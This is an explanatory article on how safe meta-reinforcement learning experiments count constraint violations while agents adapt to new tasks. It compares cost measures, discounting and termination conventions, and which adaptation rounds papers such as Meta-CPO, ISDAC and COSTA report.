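# Measuring constraint violations during adaptation in safe meta-reinforcement learning experiments

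## Safe meta-reinforcement learning and the data a safety experiment produces

Safe meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to learn new tasks quickly while keeping some harm within bounds as they learn. Researchers train an agent on many related tasks, usually in simulation, so that it can learn an unseen task in a handful of attempts. "Safe" means that the agent has a second signal beside the reward, called the cost, which records collisions, excessive speed or whatever else the designers want to limit. The field is young, and its usual test beds are still simulated robots and small grid mazes. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023) claimed the first provable guarantees for it in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

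### Reinforcement learning under a budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit, after which the environment resets. The return is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own actions. The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process.

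A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a limit. After each action the environment emits a cost as well as a reward, and the problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, and d is the budget. Khattar and colleagues use this form and allow several costs, each with its own budget.

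Papers total the costs of an episode differently, so a cost budget is hard to interpret without knowing which total it limits. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adds up the raw costs of a fixed-length episode, while Khattar and colleagues discount later costs as they discount later rewards. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for 100 steps has an undiscounted total of 100, but a discounted total of about 10 with γ = 0.9. With a budget of 25, the policy exceeds the limit under the first convention and stays within it under the second.

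A budget on expected cost also tolerates some harm. In an experiment from *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026), an agent crosses a 7 by 7 grid that contains unsafe cells. Entering an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the budget is 1.5. An agent that enters an unsafe cell once, five steps into an episode, adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to that episode's cost. A policy could do this in a quarter of its episodes and still comply, because a quarter of 5.9 is just under 1.5. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) consider expected-cost constraints a poor fit for many real applications and instead use a state-wise constraint, which requires every visited state to be safe.

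### Meta-training and meta-test

In safe meta-reinforcement learning, a task is one environment with its own dynamics, reward, cost and budget, drawn from a family of related environments. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the example of a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training the robot from scratch in a customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous, since its early behaviour would be close to random. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains the robot across many kitchens beforehand, so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

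The training across many tasks is called meta-training. It produces the meta-policy, the policy the agent starts with in any new task. In the second phase, the meta-test, the agent adapts to a new task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent adapts to each test task separately, for a set number of trials, while everything it carried over from meta-training stays frozen. What it learns in one test task therefore does not help it in the next.

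In Ni and Kamgarpour's account, meta-training happens in a simulator, where the agent may violate constraints freely because nobody gets hurt, while the meta-test stands for the real world, where violations matter. In practice the meta-test is usually a simulation too, so its violations are stand-ins for real ones. The two phases are less separate in the setting of Khattar and colleagues, where tasks arrive one after another and the learner revises its starting policy after each. Every task therefore serves first as a test and then as training data.

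Adaptation itself takes two main forms. One changes the policy's parameters by gradient steps, and its best-known example is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning. The agent first runs some episodes in the new task with the meta-policy, whose parameters are φ₀. From these data, D₀, it estimates the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the return, and it takes a step of size α in that direction:

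φ₁ = φ₀ + α ∇Ĵ(φ₀; D₀)

where Ĵ is the return estimated from the data. The agent then acts with φ₁ and can repeat the cycle. Each cycle of acting and then updating is an adaptation round, and round 0 is the one the agent runs with the meta-policy.

Meta-training chooses φ₀ so that the policy does well after the update. As Beck and colleagues explain, designers typically score only the last policy, and in the simplest case they use one episode for the update and a second for the score. This is sensible when the aim is a high return. But if a designer addresses safety only by subtracting a cost penalty from that score, the penalty applies to the adapted policy and does not directly penalise what the agent does in round 0.

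The other form keeps the parameters fixed and infers the task from recent experience. In PEARL, a widely used example, an encoder network takes the latest states, actions and rewards and produces a probability distribution over compact descriptions of the task. The policy receives a sample from this distribution as an extra input, so its behaviour changes as the distribution narrows. Li and colleagues build their safe method on the same design and also give the encoder the safety signal.

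One of their test beds shows how fast inference can be in principle. A simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah must run either forwards or backwards, and its reward is its speed in the desired direction minus a small penalty for effort. Before it moves, the runner has no evidence about which direction is desired. After a single step of real movement, an exact application of Bayes' rule would identify the direction from the reward, because the same motion would have produced a different reward in the other task. A trained encoder only approximates this.

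Moeini and colleagues study a related approach, in-context reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the history of its interaction with the task as input. There is no separate estimate of the task, and the parameters again stay fixed. In methods that work from experience in this way, the agent's behaviour can change at every step, so the boundaries between rounds are partly the experimenter's choice, and the natural choice is to count rounds in whole episodes.

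### Acting before identifying the task

Both forms of adaptation need data from the new task, which the agent can get only by acting in it. The agent must therefore act before it has learned which task it is in, so safety during adaptation is a separate question from the safety of the final policy.

In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, tasks differ only in a noise level between 0 and 0.5, which sets how often the agent makes a random move instead of the one it chose. A short route to the goal runs up the fourth column, with unsafe cells in the columns on either side. At low noise this is the best route. At higher noise the agent would enter the unsafe cells too often, so the best policy takes a longer route around the edge. The agent does not know the noise level when it starts a task, and trying the short route to find out may take it over its constraint budget. If that happens, the agent has violated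 the constraint during adaptation, even if it then keeps to the edge and its final policy is safe.

One remedy is to start with a policy that is safe in every task of the family. Such a policy is easy to find on the grid, because any policy within budget at the highest noise level is also within budget at all lower ones. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm starts from this policy and shifts probability towards more rewarding ones as it gathers evidence about the task. They compared four methods on ten sampled tasks, and all four stayed within the limit throughout. All four started from the same safe policy, so their good behaviour in round 0 came from that policy and can't be used to compare the methods.

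The remedy assumes, as Ni and Kamgarpour state explicitly, that a single policy can satisfy the constraint in every task with a margin to spare. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, likewise constrain the meta-policy during meta-training so that it is safe across the whole task family. If the tasks require contradictory behavior, such a policy may not exist. In that case, an agent that cannot yet tell the tasks apart will exceed the budget in some of them at the start, however it adapts.

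How much this matters depends on the application. Beck and colleagues distinguish applications that allow a period of free exploration, where only the final policy's performance matters, from those where the agent must perform from its first step. They add that free exploration leads to more risk-taking. The distinction is mild for rewards, since a poor early episode mostly wastes time, but a good policy in round 4 does not undo a collision in round 0.

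Several groups therefore define safety to include the early rounds. Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every test episode, starting with the first. Ni and Kamgarpour require every policy the algorithm uses to be within the limit, and Xu and Zhu call the corresponding property anytime safety. The earlier method in Cho and Sun (2023), *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, combined a MAML-style scheme with an update rule that takes the constraints into account. Ni and Kamgarpour read that work as guaranteeing compliance for the adapted policy but not addressing safe exploration during the test. Both kinds of method can fairly be called "safe", which is a good reason to look at what the experimenters recorded.

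### The cost table

A fully recorded meta-test produces a table of costs. Each entry is the total cost of one episode, labeled by task, adaptation round, episode within that round, and random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the chance events of a run, so repeating the run with other seeds gives an idea of how much of the result was luck. An experiment with 30 test tasks, five rounds, ten episodes per round and three seeds would produce 30 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 4,500 entries.

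A table of 4,500 numbers is too large to take in, so every published safety figure reduces it to a few, and papers do this in different ways. On one of their benchmarks, Li and colleagues use 30 test tasks and three seeds, count the unsafe steps in an episode, and plot the average over all the tasks beside separate curves for five of them. Xu and Zhu plot the average reward and the largest cost across test tasks at each adaptation step. Ni and Kamgarpour average over ten runs and draw a new task for each, so the spread between runs mixes chance with real differences between tasks. Khattar and colleagues take the policy that the learning algorithm returns for each task and average its cost minus the budget over the tasks. A reader needs the underlying table to convert one of these figures into another.

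Suppose, as an invented example, that the budget is 25 in each of four test tasks and the agent goes through rounds 0 to 4. Each number below is the average cost per episode in one round, over enough episodes and seeds to approximate the expected cost of the policy in use.

| Task (invented data, budget 25) | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
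| B | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 24 | 20 | 18 |
| D | 30 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 29 |

In task C, the agent exceeds the budget of 25 in rounds 0 and 1 and stays below it from round 2 onwards. In task D, it exceeds the budget in every round.

Turning such a table into a published claim of safety involves four choices. The first is what counts as a violation, which might be a single unsafe step, an episode over budget or an expected cost over budget. (The invented table averages over episodes, so it can't be used to count violations of the first two kinds.) The second is whether to include every episode or only those after the agent has adapted. The third is how to add up costs, including whether a low-cost round can offset a high-cost one. The fourth is which test tasks to use and whether to report their average or the worst of them as the main result. The experimenter also has to judge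 how closely the test tasks resemble those the agent will meet in use. Researchers call any difference between them distribution shift.

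## What an experiment counts as a violation

To count violations, an experimenter needs a rule that turns the log of an episode into a number. Let an episode run from step 0 to step T, with cost c_t at step t and budget d. Let u_t equal 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Published work uses at least five quantities built from these symbols, and a policy can look safe on one and unsafe on another.

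### Costs measured against a budget

The constraint in a CMDP often limits expected discounted cost, so the measure closest to the theory is the amount by which a policy exceeds that limit:

E[Σ γᵗ c_t] − d

Here Σ sums over the steps of an episode and E averages over episodes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) likewise defines the violation in an episode as the expected cost minus the budget. This signed excess is negative when the policy stays under its budget. Experimenters can't observe it directly, because it depends on all the episodes the policy might produce, so they estimate it by averaging over the episodes they ran.

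A single episode also has an excess of its own, and the simplest version leaves out the discounting:

Σ c_t − d

Experimenters can subtract the budget from each episode's total cost and average the result over episodes, or report the share of episodes that exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy's cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten exceeds the budget by 75. A constraint in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) would rule out this policy because it requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1.

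### Unsafe steps and unsafe episodes

The next measure ignores the size of the cost and counts the steps spent in unsafe states:

N = Σ u_t

Total cost and violation count can rank episodes differently when some violations are worse than others. If the budget is 40, an episode with one crash of cost 50 is over budget with N = 1, while an episode with thirty scrapes of cost 1 each is within budget with N = 30.

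A coarser measure records only whether the episode contained any unsafe step. It equals 1 if N ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average over episodes estimates P(N ≥ 1). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) plots this average, the fraction of episodes with at least one safety violation, for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

The three invented policies below show how much these measures can differ. Each episode has 100 steps, and each unsafe step counts as 1 against a budget of 25.

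| Policy (invented) | Average unsafe steps | Episodes over budget | Episodes with any unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: one unsafe step in every episode | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Q: 20 unsafe steps in every episode | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| R: 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten | 10 | 10% | 10% |

Policy P is the safest by the average count. P and Q tie for safest by the share of episodes over budget, and R is the safest by the share of episodes with any unsafe step. The right ranking depends on the harm an unsafe step does. If an unsafe step means slightly more strain on a motor, P is preferable. If it means hitting a pedestrian, P does so in every episode, and R is the least bad, though all three policies are terrible.

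One inequality connects the last two measures. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

If episodes average 0.02 unsafe steps, at most 2 percent of them contain one. If the average is 1 or more, it no longer limits that share, because every episode could contain an unsafe step.

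The fifth measure is the probability of never entering an unsafe state:

P(u_t = 0 for every t)

Over the same T steps, the probability of staying safe is 1 − P(N ≥ 1). The two differ when the definition of safety has no time limit but the test does, because the test result depends on the length of the episodes. If an agent has an independent 0.1 percent risk of a violation at every step, about 90 percent of its 100-step episodes will be free of violations, but only about 37 percent of its 1,000-step episodes will be, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

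These measures disagree only when some harm is tolerated. If costs are never negative, and are positive exactly in the unsafe states, then a policy with zero expected cost also has zero unsafe steps and zero probability of a violation, whether or not costs are discounted. *FISAR* (2020) uses a similar equivalence to rewrite a constraint on every step as an undiscounted count with a limit of zero. The choice of measure matters when the limit is above zero, and it matters more if good behaviour at one step can offset bad behaviour at another. Ni and Kamgarpour allow such offsetting in their theory, though not in their grid experiment, by letting the constraint signal range from −1 to 1. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses step-by-step penalties so that an agent can't offset a hard impact by behaving well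 in the rest of the episode.

### Discounting in the grid experiment

In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, an unsafe cell has a cost of 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit is 1.5. If an agent enters an unsafe cell only once, at step t, with probability p, its expected discounted cost is p × 10 × 0.9ᵗ. The policy complies as long as p is no larger than 0.15 / 0.9ᵗ, so discounting permits a higher probability of violation at later steps.

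| Step of entry | Discounted cost of a certain entry | Highest probability of entry within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15% |
| 5 | 5.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.49 | 43% |
| 15 | 2.06 | 73% |
| 18 | 1.501 | 99.9% |
| 19 | 1.35 | 100% |

With discounting, a guaranteed entry at step 18 exceeds the limit by less than 0.001, and a guaranteed entry at step 19 or later satisfies it. A 15 percent chance of entry at step 0 also satisfies the limit. Without discounting, a guaranteed entry has a cost of 10 at any step, which is more than six times the limit. By the coarser measure, every episode with a guaranteed entry contains a violation.

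An agent can satisfy the constraint without ever leaving an unsafe region, even though Ni and Kamgarpour describe the aim as limiting the total time spent in such regions. If each unsafe step costs 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that enters at step 40 and stays forever has a discounted cost of 10 × 0.9⁴⁰ / (1 − 0.9), or about 1.48, which is within the limit.

This grid gives the agent little reason to delay entering unsafe cells. The same discount applies to the reward, so if an agent waits 19 steps before taking a risky shortcut, everything it earns afterwards is worth only about 14 percent of its full value. The maze is also only seven cells wide, so most entries would probably come early. Still, readers can't tell from a curve of constraint values how often the agents entered unsafe cells. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent also adds up the costs of a sampled run without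 discounting, then compares the total with a discounted prediction. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but an experimenter who copied it literally would measure a different quantity.

Mestres and colleagues give a general form of the problem. For an episode that ends at step T,

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ γ⁻ᵀ × E[Σ γᵗ u_t]

In the grid, a limit of 1.5 with a cost of 10 per entry allows 0.15 discounted entries. For episodes that end at step 10, the inequality caps the probability of a violation at 43 percent. For episodes that end at step 19 or later, the cap is above 100 percent, so a policy could violate the constraint in every episode and still meet the discounted limit. The cap rises more slowly when the discount factor is closer to 1. At step 100, the multiplier γ⁻ᵀ is about 2.7 with γ = 0.99 and nearly 38,000 with γ = 0.9.

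### When the first violation ends the episode

Many simulators end an episode when the agent crashes. This is often realistic, but it limits the violation count N to 0 or 1 per episode. Safe steps have zero cost, so the episode's total cost can't exceed the cost of one unsafe step.

Suppose each step of a 1,000-step episode has an independent 1 percent chance of being unsafe. The episode contains 10 unsafe steps on average if it always runs to the end, but just under 1 if it stops at the first unsafe step. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 5, the same behaviour fails when episodes run to the end and passes when they stop early. The formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) sums costs only to the actual end of the episode, so it does not remove this difference.

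Stopping episodes at the first violation doesn't change the share of episodes with any unsafe step, because that share doesn't depend on what happens afterward. It also doesn't change the rate per step. The shortened episodes last about 100 steps on average, so both versions give about one violation per 100 steps. An experimenter who stops episodes early can therefore make the violation count interpretable by also reporting the average episode length.

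Stopping can also inflate the count. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) mentions sending the agent, after any violation, to a failure state that it can't leave and that carries a heavy penalty. If the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each remaining step in that state, the total mostly measures how early the agent crashed. In a 1,000-step episode, a crash at step 200 adds 800 to the total, while a crash at step 900 adds 100.

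Letting episodes continue after a violation can also help training. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, points out that an agent whose episodes always end at a violation never learns how to recover from one. In its method, "termination" means that the learning algorithm stops counting future reward, with a probability that grows with the severity of the violation, while the simulation continues. So if a method "terminates" on violations, its reported counts are not necessarily capped.

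### Unsafe steps in the HalfCheetah experiments

Li and colleagues object to constraints in expectation because an agent can satisfy one and still violate safety requirements in particular states. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Whether the robot has broken this rule depends on the state at the moment it lets go. The damage is irreversible, and a good average over earlier glasses doesn't make up for it.

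Li and colleagues therefore define safety as a probability. Let g_t equal 1 if the state at step t is safe and 0 otherwise. The safety value of a policy is

P(the agent never enters an unsafe state) = E[g₀ × g₁ × g₂ × …]

A single unsafe step makes the whole product zero, however many other steps are safe. The probability of staying safe depends on the agent's physical state and its belief about which task it is in, so it is an average over the tasks that the agent still considers possible. A value of 0.9 could mean a 10 percent risk in every task, or certain failure in one task that the agent considers 10 percent likely and perfect safety in all the others.

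The safety value is defined recursively. It is zero in an unsafe state, and in a safe state it equals the average safety value of the states that may follow. It can be learned from this recursion in principle, but the recursion is not stable enough for standard methods, so the authors train on a discounted version. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe until the episode ends, if the episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ_h, where γ_h is the safety discount factor. This version penalizes late violations less. For a policy that always has its first violation at step 100, the true safety value is 0, but with γ_h = 0.99 the discounted value is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The authors prove that the gap between the true and discounted values vanishes as γ_h approaches 1.

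Their algorithm, ISDAC (Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic), trains one policy for reward and a second only for safety. A neural network estimates the discounted safety value of each action the first policy proposes. If the estimate falls below a threshold just under 1, the agent takes the second policy's action instead.

The experiments use the HalfCheetah runner in two settings. In HalfCheetah-Fwd-Back, the runner must keep its speed at or below 6.0. The reward grows with speed, so reward and safety conflict in both the forward and backward tasks. In HalfCheetah-Vel, the speed limit is 1.5. Each of the 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks has its own target speed between 0 and 3, and the reward falls as the runner's speed moves away from the target. For targets up to 1.5, following the reward keeps the runner safe, but for higher targets the runner must run slower than its target to stay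 within the limit.

Li and colleagues compared ISDAC with ordinary PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and with a version they call PEARL-Lagrangian, which limits expected trajectory cost by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and adjusting the weight during training. They tested each method repeatedly during meta-training and plotted the return and the number of unsafe steps per episode, as means with one standard deviation over the three seeds. In addition to the averages, they plotted separate panels for each direction in Fwd-Back and for five Vel tasks that span the range of targets.

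| Method | Return | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | high | many |
| PEARL-Lagrangian | no verdict in words | fewer than PEARL, but not close to zero |
| ISDAC | competitive | near zero |

The entries are in words rather than numbers because these results appear in plots and prose, without a table. On the Vel tasks with low targets, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL. On Vel tasks with targets above 1.5, it kept violations low and gave up some return.

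Targets are uniform between 0 and 3, so in about half the tasks even an agent that ignores safety has good reason to stay under 1.5. An average over all 30 tasks mixes these easy cases with the hard ones. The separate panels for high targets show that ISDAC's low violation count doesn't come only from the easy half.

The result is weaker evidence for the safety value itself. The training objective is the probability of never being unsafe, but the reported measure is the average number of unsafe steps, which doesn't determine that probability. An average of 0.5 could come from one unsafe step in half the episodes or from ten unsafe steps in one episode out of twenty. "Near zero" is also hard to interpret because the plot's axis has to include PEARL's severe violations, so an average of 3 might look like zero. A plot of the share of episodes with any unsafe step would have matched the safety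 value's definition.

The comparison with PEARL-Lagrangian has a similar weakness. That method aims to keep expected cost under a budget, but the description of the experiment doesn't give the budget's value. If it was, say, 10 unsafe steps per episode, an agent that averaged 10 did what it was designed to do, and it would be fair to say the two methods had different goals. The experiment also leaves out earlier safe meta-reinforcement learning methods by Khattar, Cho, Xu and their colleagues, because attempts to get satisfactory performance from them within the interaction budget failed. It therefore doesn't show how those methods compare on unsafe steps.

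Perhaps most important, all tasks within a setting share the same speed limit and, as described, differ only in their rewards, so running slowly is safe in all of them. The agent can therefore know what is safe without identifying the task, though it must identify the task to earn a high return. Varying the limit or the dynamics across tasks would better test the authors' central idea that safety depends on what the agent believes about its task.

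### The case for expected cost

Some harms really do add up. A robot that draws a little too much power at one step can make up for it at the next, and what its owner cares about is the total energy per run. Wear on a gearbox is similar. No single step is unsafe, so there is nothing sensible for N to count, and a policy's average total over many runs is a good estimate of the maintenance bill. For such harms expected cost is the right measure, and a state-wise rule would forbid harmless peaks. (This argument supports the undiscounted total. Wear at step 90 costs the owner as much as wear at step 0.)

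The other argument for expected discounted cost is mathematical convenience because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, it has the same structure as expected return. If both use the same discount factor, a designer can subtract the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the reward and pass the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The probability of any violation doesn't split into a sum over steps, because a second violation adds nothing once the first has happened. Wachi and colleagues call constraining this probability directly quite challenging and note that most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions. They add that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually bring more safety but less reward.

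Mestres and colleagues' theory covers a direct limit on the probability of a violation, but training with that limit tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, with only one yes or no per episode. They instead trained on a cumulative cost, designed so that a limit on the cost implies a limit on the probability. In its basic form, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), a safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, so by the inequality above, the probability of any violation is also at most δ.

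With episodes of 500 steps and δ = 0.05, an unsafe step adds 0.9999 to the total cost and a safe step subtracts 0.0001. The agent therefore needs 9,999 safe steps, about 20 full episodes, to offset one unsafe step. This rule is stricter than the probability limit requires, since it would reject a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of fifty, even though its probability of a violation is only 2 percent. The paper's experiments used a smoothed version of this cost with a discount factor below 1, which loosens the guarantee somewhat.

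Expected cost is convenient for training, but that is a weak reason to report it alone. Mestres and colleagues optimised a cumulative cost, then used their logs to plot the share of episodes with at least one violation. An experimenter who records u_t at every step can compute both that share and the number of unsafe steps from the same runs, whatever quantity the algorithm was trained to limit.

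## Which episodes of adaptation are counted

Even if experimenters log every unsafe step, they must choose which episodes to summarise. An agent may run for a million steps in simulated training tasks, thousands more while it adapts to a test task, and then a few extra episodes while the experimenter measures the result. Violations can be common in one stage and absent in another, so the choice of episodes can greatly change the reported result.

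### Four phases and who bears the harm

For this purpose an agent's life has four phases.

| Phase | Policy in use | Who bears the harm | Usual treatment in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | changes constantly | nobody, if it happens in simulation | some papers plot it, apart from the test results |
| Round 0 | the meta-policy | people and equipment in the new environment | papers that claim safety throughout adaptation include it, others often don't |
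| Later data-gathering rounds | partly adapted policies | people and equipment in the new environment | as for round 0 |
| Evaluation | the adapted policy | whoever lives with the agent afterwards | nearly every paper reports it |

The agent also gathers data in round 0, but that round has its own row because the agent's behaviour in it depends entirely on meta-training. In later rounds the agent has learned from the new task, so the update rule may also contribute to violations.

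Suppose an agent makes five updates in a test task and is then evaluated. It gathers the data for these updates with the meta-policy and the first four updated policies, so the fifth runs only in the evaluation. A paper that reports only the fifth policy's cost leaves out every episode the agent used to adapt.

The final policy still matters because the agent may be deployed for years after adaptation, and the evaluation episodes estimate its constraint cost per episode during that time. In the invented table from the first section, with a budget of 25, the agent in task C exceeds the budget by 15 per episode in round 0 and by 5 in round 1, a total excess of 200 with ten episodes per round. In task D the final policy exceeds the budget by 4 per episode, so it reaches the same total after 50 episodes of deployment. If the harm is wear on a gearbox, D is clearly worse over a long deployment.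 But few owners would accept the early rounds of C in exchange for a good policy later if the harm is a collision with a person.

### A safe final policy and safe exploration

Ni and Kamgarpour define the stricter view formally. An algorithm that uses the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K in a test task "ensures safe exploration" if every one of them is feasible, meaning that its expected discounted cost in that task stays within the limit. Xu and Zhu's anytime safety is the same requirement if it applies to every adaptation step, which seems the most natural reading. A guarantee for the returned policy covers only the policy that the algorithm outputs at the end.

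The two standards give different results in the invented example. In round 4 the average costs in tasks A to D are 10, 15, 18 and 29, so only D is over budget. Over all rounds, C fails as well, because its earlier policies had costs of 40 and 30. An experimenter who drops rounds 0 and 1 as a warm-up period would count three of the four tasks as safe, as would one who looks only at round 4, but only two are safe under the definition of safe exploration.

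Safe exploration limits expected cost, so a feasible policy can still have bad episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour's conference slides describe it as "no constraint violation during interaction with the test task", which a casual reader would take to mean that nothing bad happens. Their algorithm mixes a safe policy with a more rewarding candidate by drawing one of the two at the start of an episode and following it throughout, so a single episode can incur the candidate's full cost.

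The cost limit in the grid experiment is 1.5. With invented expected costs of 0.5 for the safe policy and 5.5 for the candidate, a mixture that picks the candidate 20 percent of the time has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.5. The mixture is feasible, so the agent explores safely by the definition, yet in one run out of five it follows a policy whose expected cost is more than three times the limit. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the mixture. But an experimenter who wants to check such a claim has to group the logged episodes by mixture, because grouping them by the policy drawn will show violations.

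The agent must also judge feasibility from data. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the test task is known. An agent that estimates costs from a handful of episodes can choose an update that looks safe under its estimates but is unsafe in the actual task. Even with the guarantee, experiments therefore still need to measure costs in the early rounds, when the estimates are worst.

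### The cost curves of Meta-CPO

Experimenters did not always separate these phases. Cho and Sun presented their method, Meta-CPO, as the first attempt at fast adaptation with safety specifications. It builds on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which updates a policy to raise the return while keeping the new policy close to the old one and its predicted cost under the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO only lowers the cost.

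The experiments used three simulated environments from Safety Gym, a common benchmark suite. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle and must stay inside a safe region. Car-Circle-Hazard is similar but uses a car and adds hazards to avoid. In Point-Button, the robot must touch the right button without touching other buttons or stepping on hazards. In each iteration of meta-training, the algorithm samples five tasks and makes five updates in each, collecting fresh episodes with the current policy before every update.

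Cho and Sun don't state whether their return and cost curves for unseen test tasks include the episodes that the agent collected for its updates, or only episodes run afterwards with the adapted policy. They describe deploying the meta-trained policies "with few-shot adaptation and evaluating them in return and cost", and plot the results against training iterations, in separate panels from the meta-training results.

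In the invented task C, whether the run exceeds the budget of 25 depends on which rounds are counted. If the agent uses rounds 0 to 3 to gather data and round 4 for evaluation, the average cost of the data-gathering rounds is (40 + 30 + 24 + 20) / 4 = 28.5, while the cost of the evaluation round is 18. An experimenter who counts the data-gathering rounds would plot the run above the dashed line, and one who counts only the evaluation round would plot it well below.

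The question matters more in Car-Circle-Hazard, because Cho and Sun lowered the limit from 10 in training to 5 in the test. They report that Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit while the other methods behaved unstably or failed. When higher reward means less safety, a constrained learner tends to operate close to its limit, so a policy trained for a limit of 10 may well be near 10 in round 0, twice what the test allows. The agent can then adapt very well and still have broken the new limit in its first episodes, which a curve of adapted policies would not show.

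Ni and Kamgarpour criticize the method for not addressing exploration in the test phase. This seems right for round 0, because the outer update in meta-training constrains the costs of the adapted policies, averaged over tasks. The criticism is a little harsh for the later rounds, since each local update includes the cost limit, at least approximately.

Cho and Sun also have a partial answer for round 0. They argue that, with carefully chosen step sizes, each new meta-policy is at least as good in both return and cost as the average adapted policy it was built from. If that holds, the meta-policy keeps some of the adapted policies' safety. But the comparison is averaged over the sampled training tasks, so it can't rule out a high cost in one new task. For computational reasons, they had to use a simpler measure of the distance between policies, which they concede can compromise the guarantee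 of steady improvement. To compensate, they made several local updates instead of one. In a test task, each extra update requires another batch of episodes with an unfinished policy, which lengthens the uncounted part of the test.

### Gathering context before the evaluation

Methods that infer the task from experience have the same problem in another form. The agent first acts in the test task to collect context, the experience from which it infers the task. It then fixes its inference, and the experimenter runs evaluation episodes. No parameters change, so it is tempting to treat the context episodes as a kind of calibration. They still take place in the new environment, with an agent that does not know what is safe there. (In the formulation of Li and colleagues, the agent updates its belief within each episode, so a count that starts at step 0 includes the adaptation.)

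*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from recorded data and must then identify a test task by acting in it. The tasks share their dynamics and rewards and differ only in their cost functions. In the environment AntDir, for example, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving to the right, and each of three tasks has its own winding safe route. The routes overlap little, so a policy that is safe in one task is usually unsafe in another.

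Their method, COSTA, works in these steps:

1. During training, an encoder learns to turn a record of behaviour and costs into an embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. COSTA keeps a few embeddings from every training task; up to ten are enough in typical cases.
2. In the test task, the agent tries out these embeddings one after another. With each it behaves as if it were in the corresponding training task.
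3. If the total cost of an episode passes the limit by more than a set margin, the agent stops the episode.
4. COSTA scores the collected episodes, preferring those with high reward and acceptable cost, and computes the final embedding from the best ones.
5. The experimenter evaluates the policy with this final embedding.

Guan and colleagues average their main results over all tasks, ten evaluation episodes and five seeds, and scale costs so that the limit is 1. They compare COSTA with several methods built on the same learning algorithm, including FOCAL, which uses a different encoder, and a version of FOCAL that receives the identity of the test task.

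| Method | Average cost after offline training | Average cost after online adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| COSTA | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| FOCAL | 0.65 | 3.86 |
| FOCAL, given the test task | not applicable | 0.53 |
| CORRO | 1.80 | 5.42 |
| PEARL | 1.85 | 4.66 |

These are averages over six environments. Judged by the first column alone, FOCAL would appear safe on average. Its cost rose to nearly four times the limit when the agent had to infer its task, and fell back to 0.53 when Guan and colleagues told it the task. Most of the danger in FOCAL's adapted policy therefore came from inferring the task incorrectly. This is good evidence that experimenters should evaluate agents after real adaptation.

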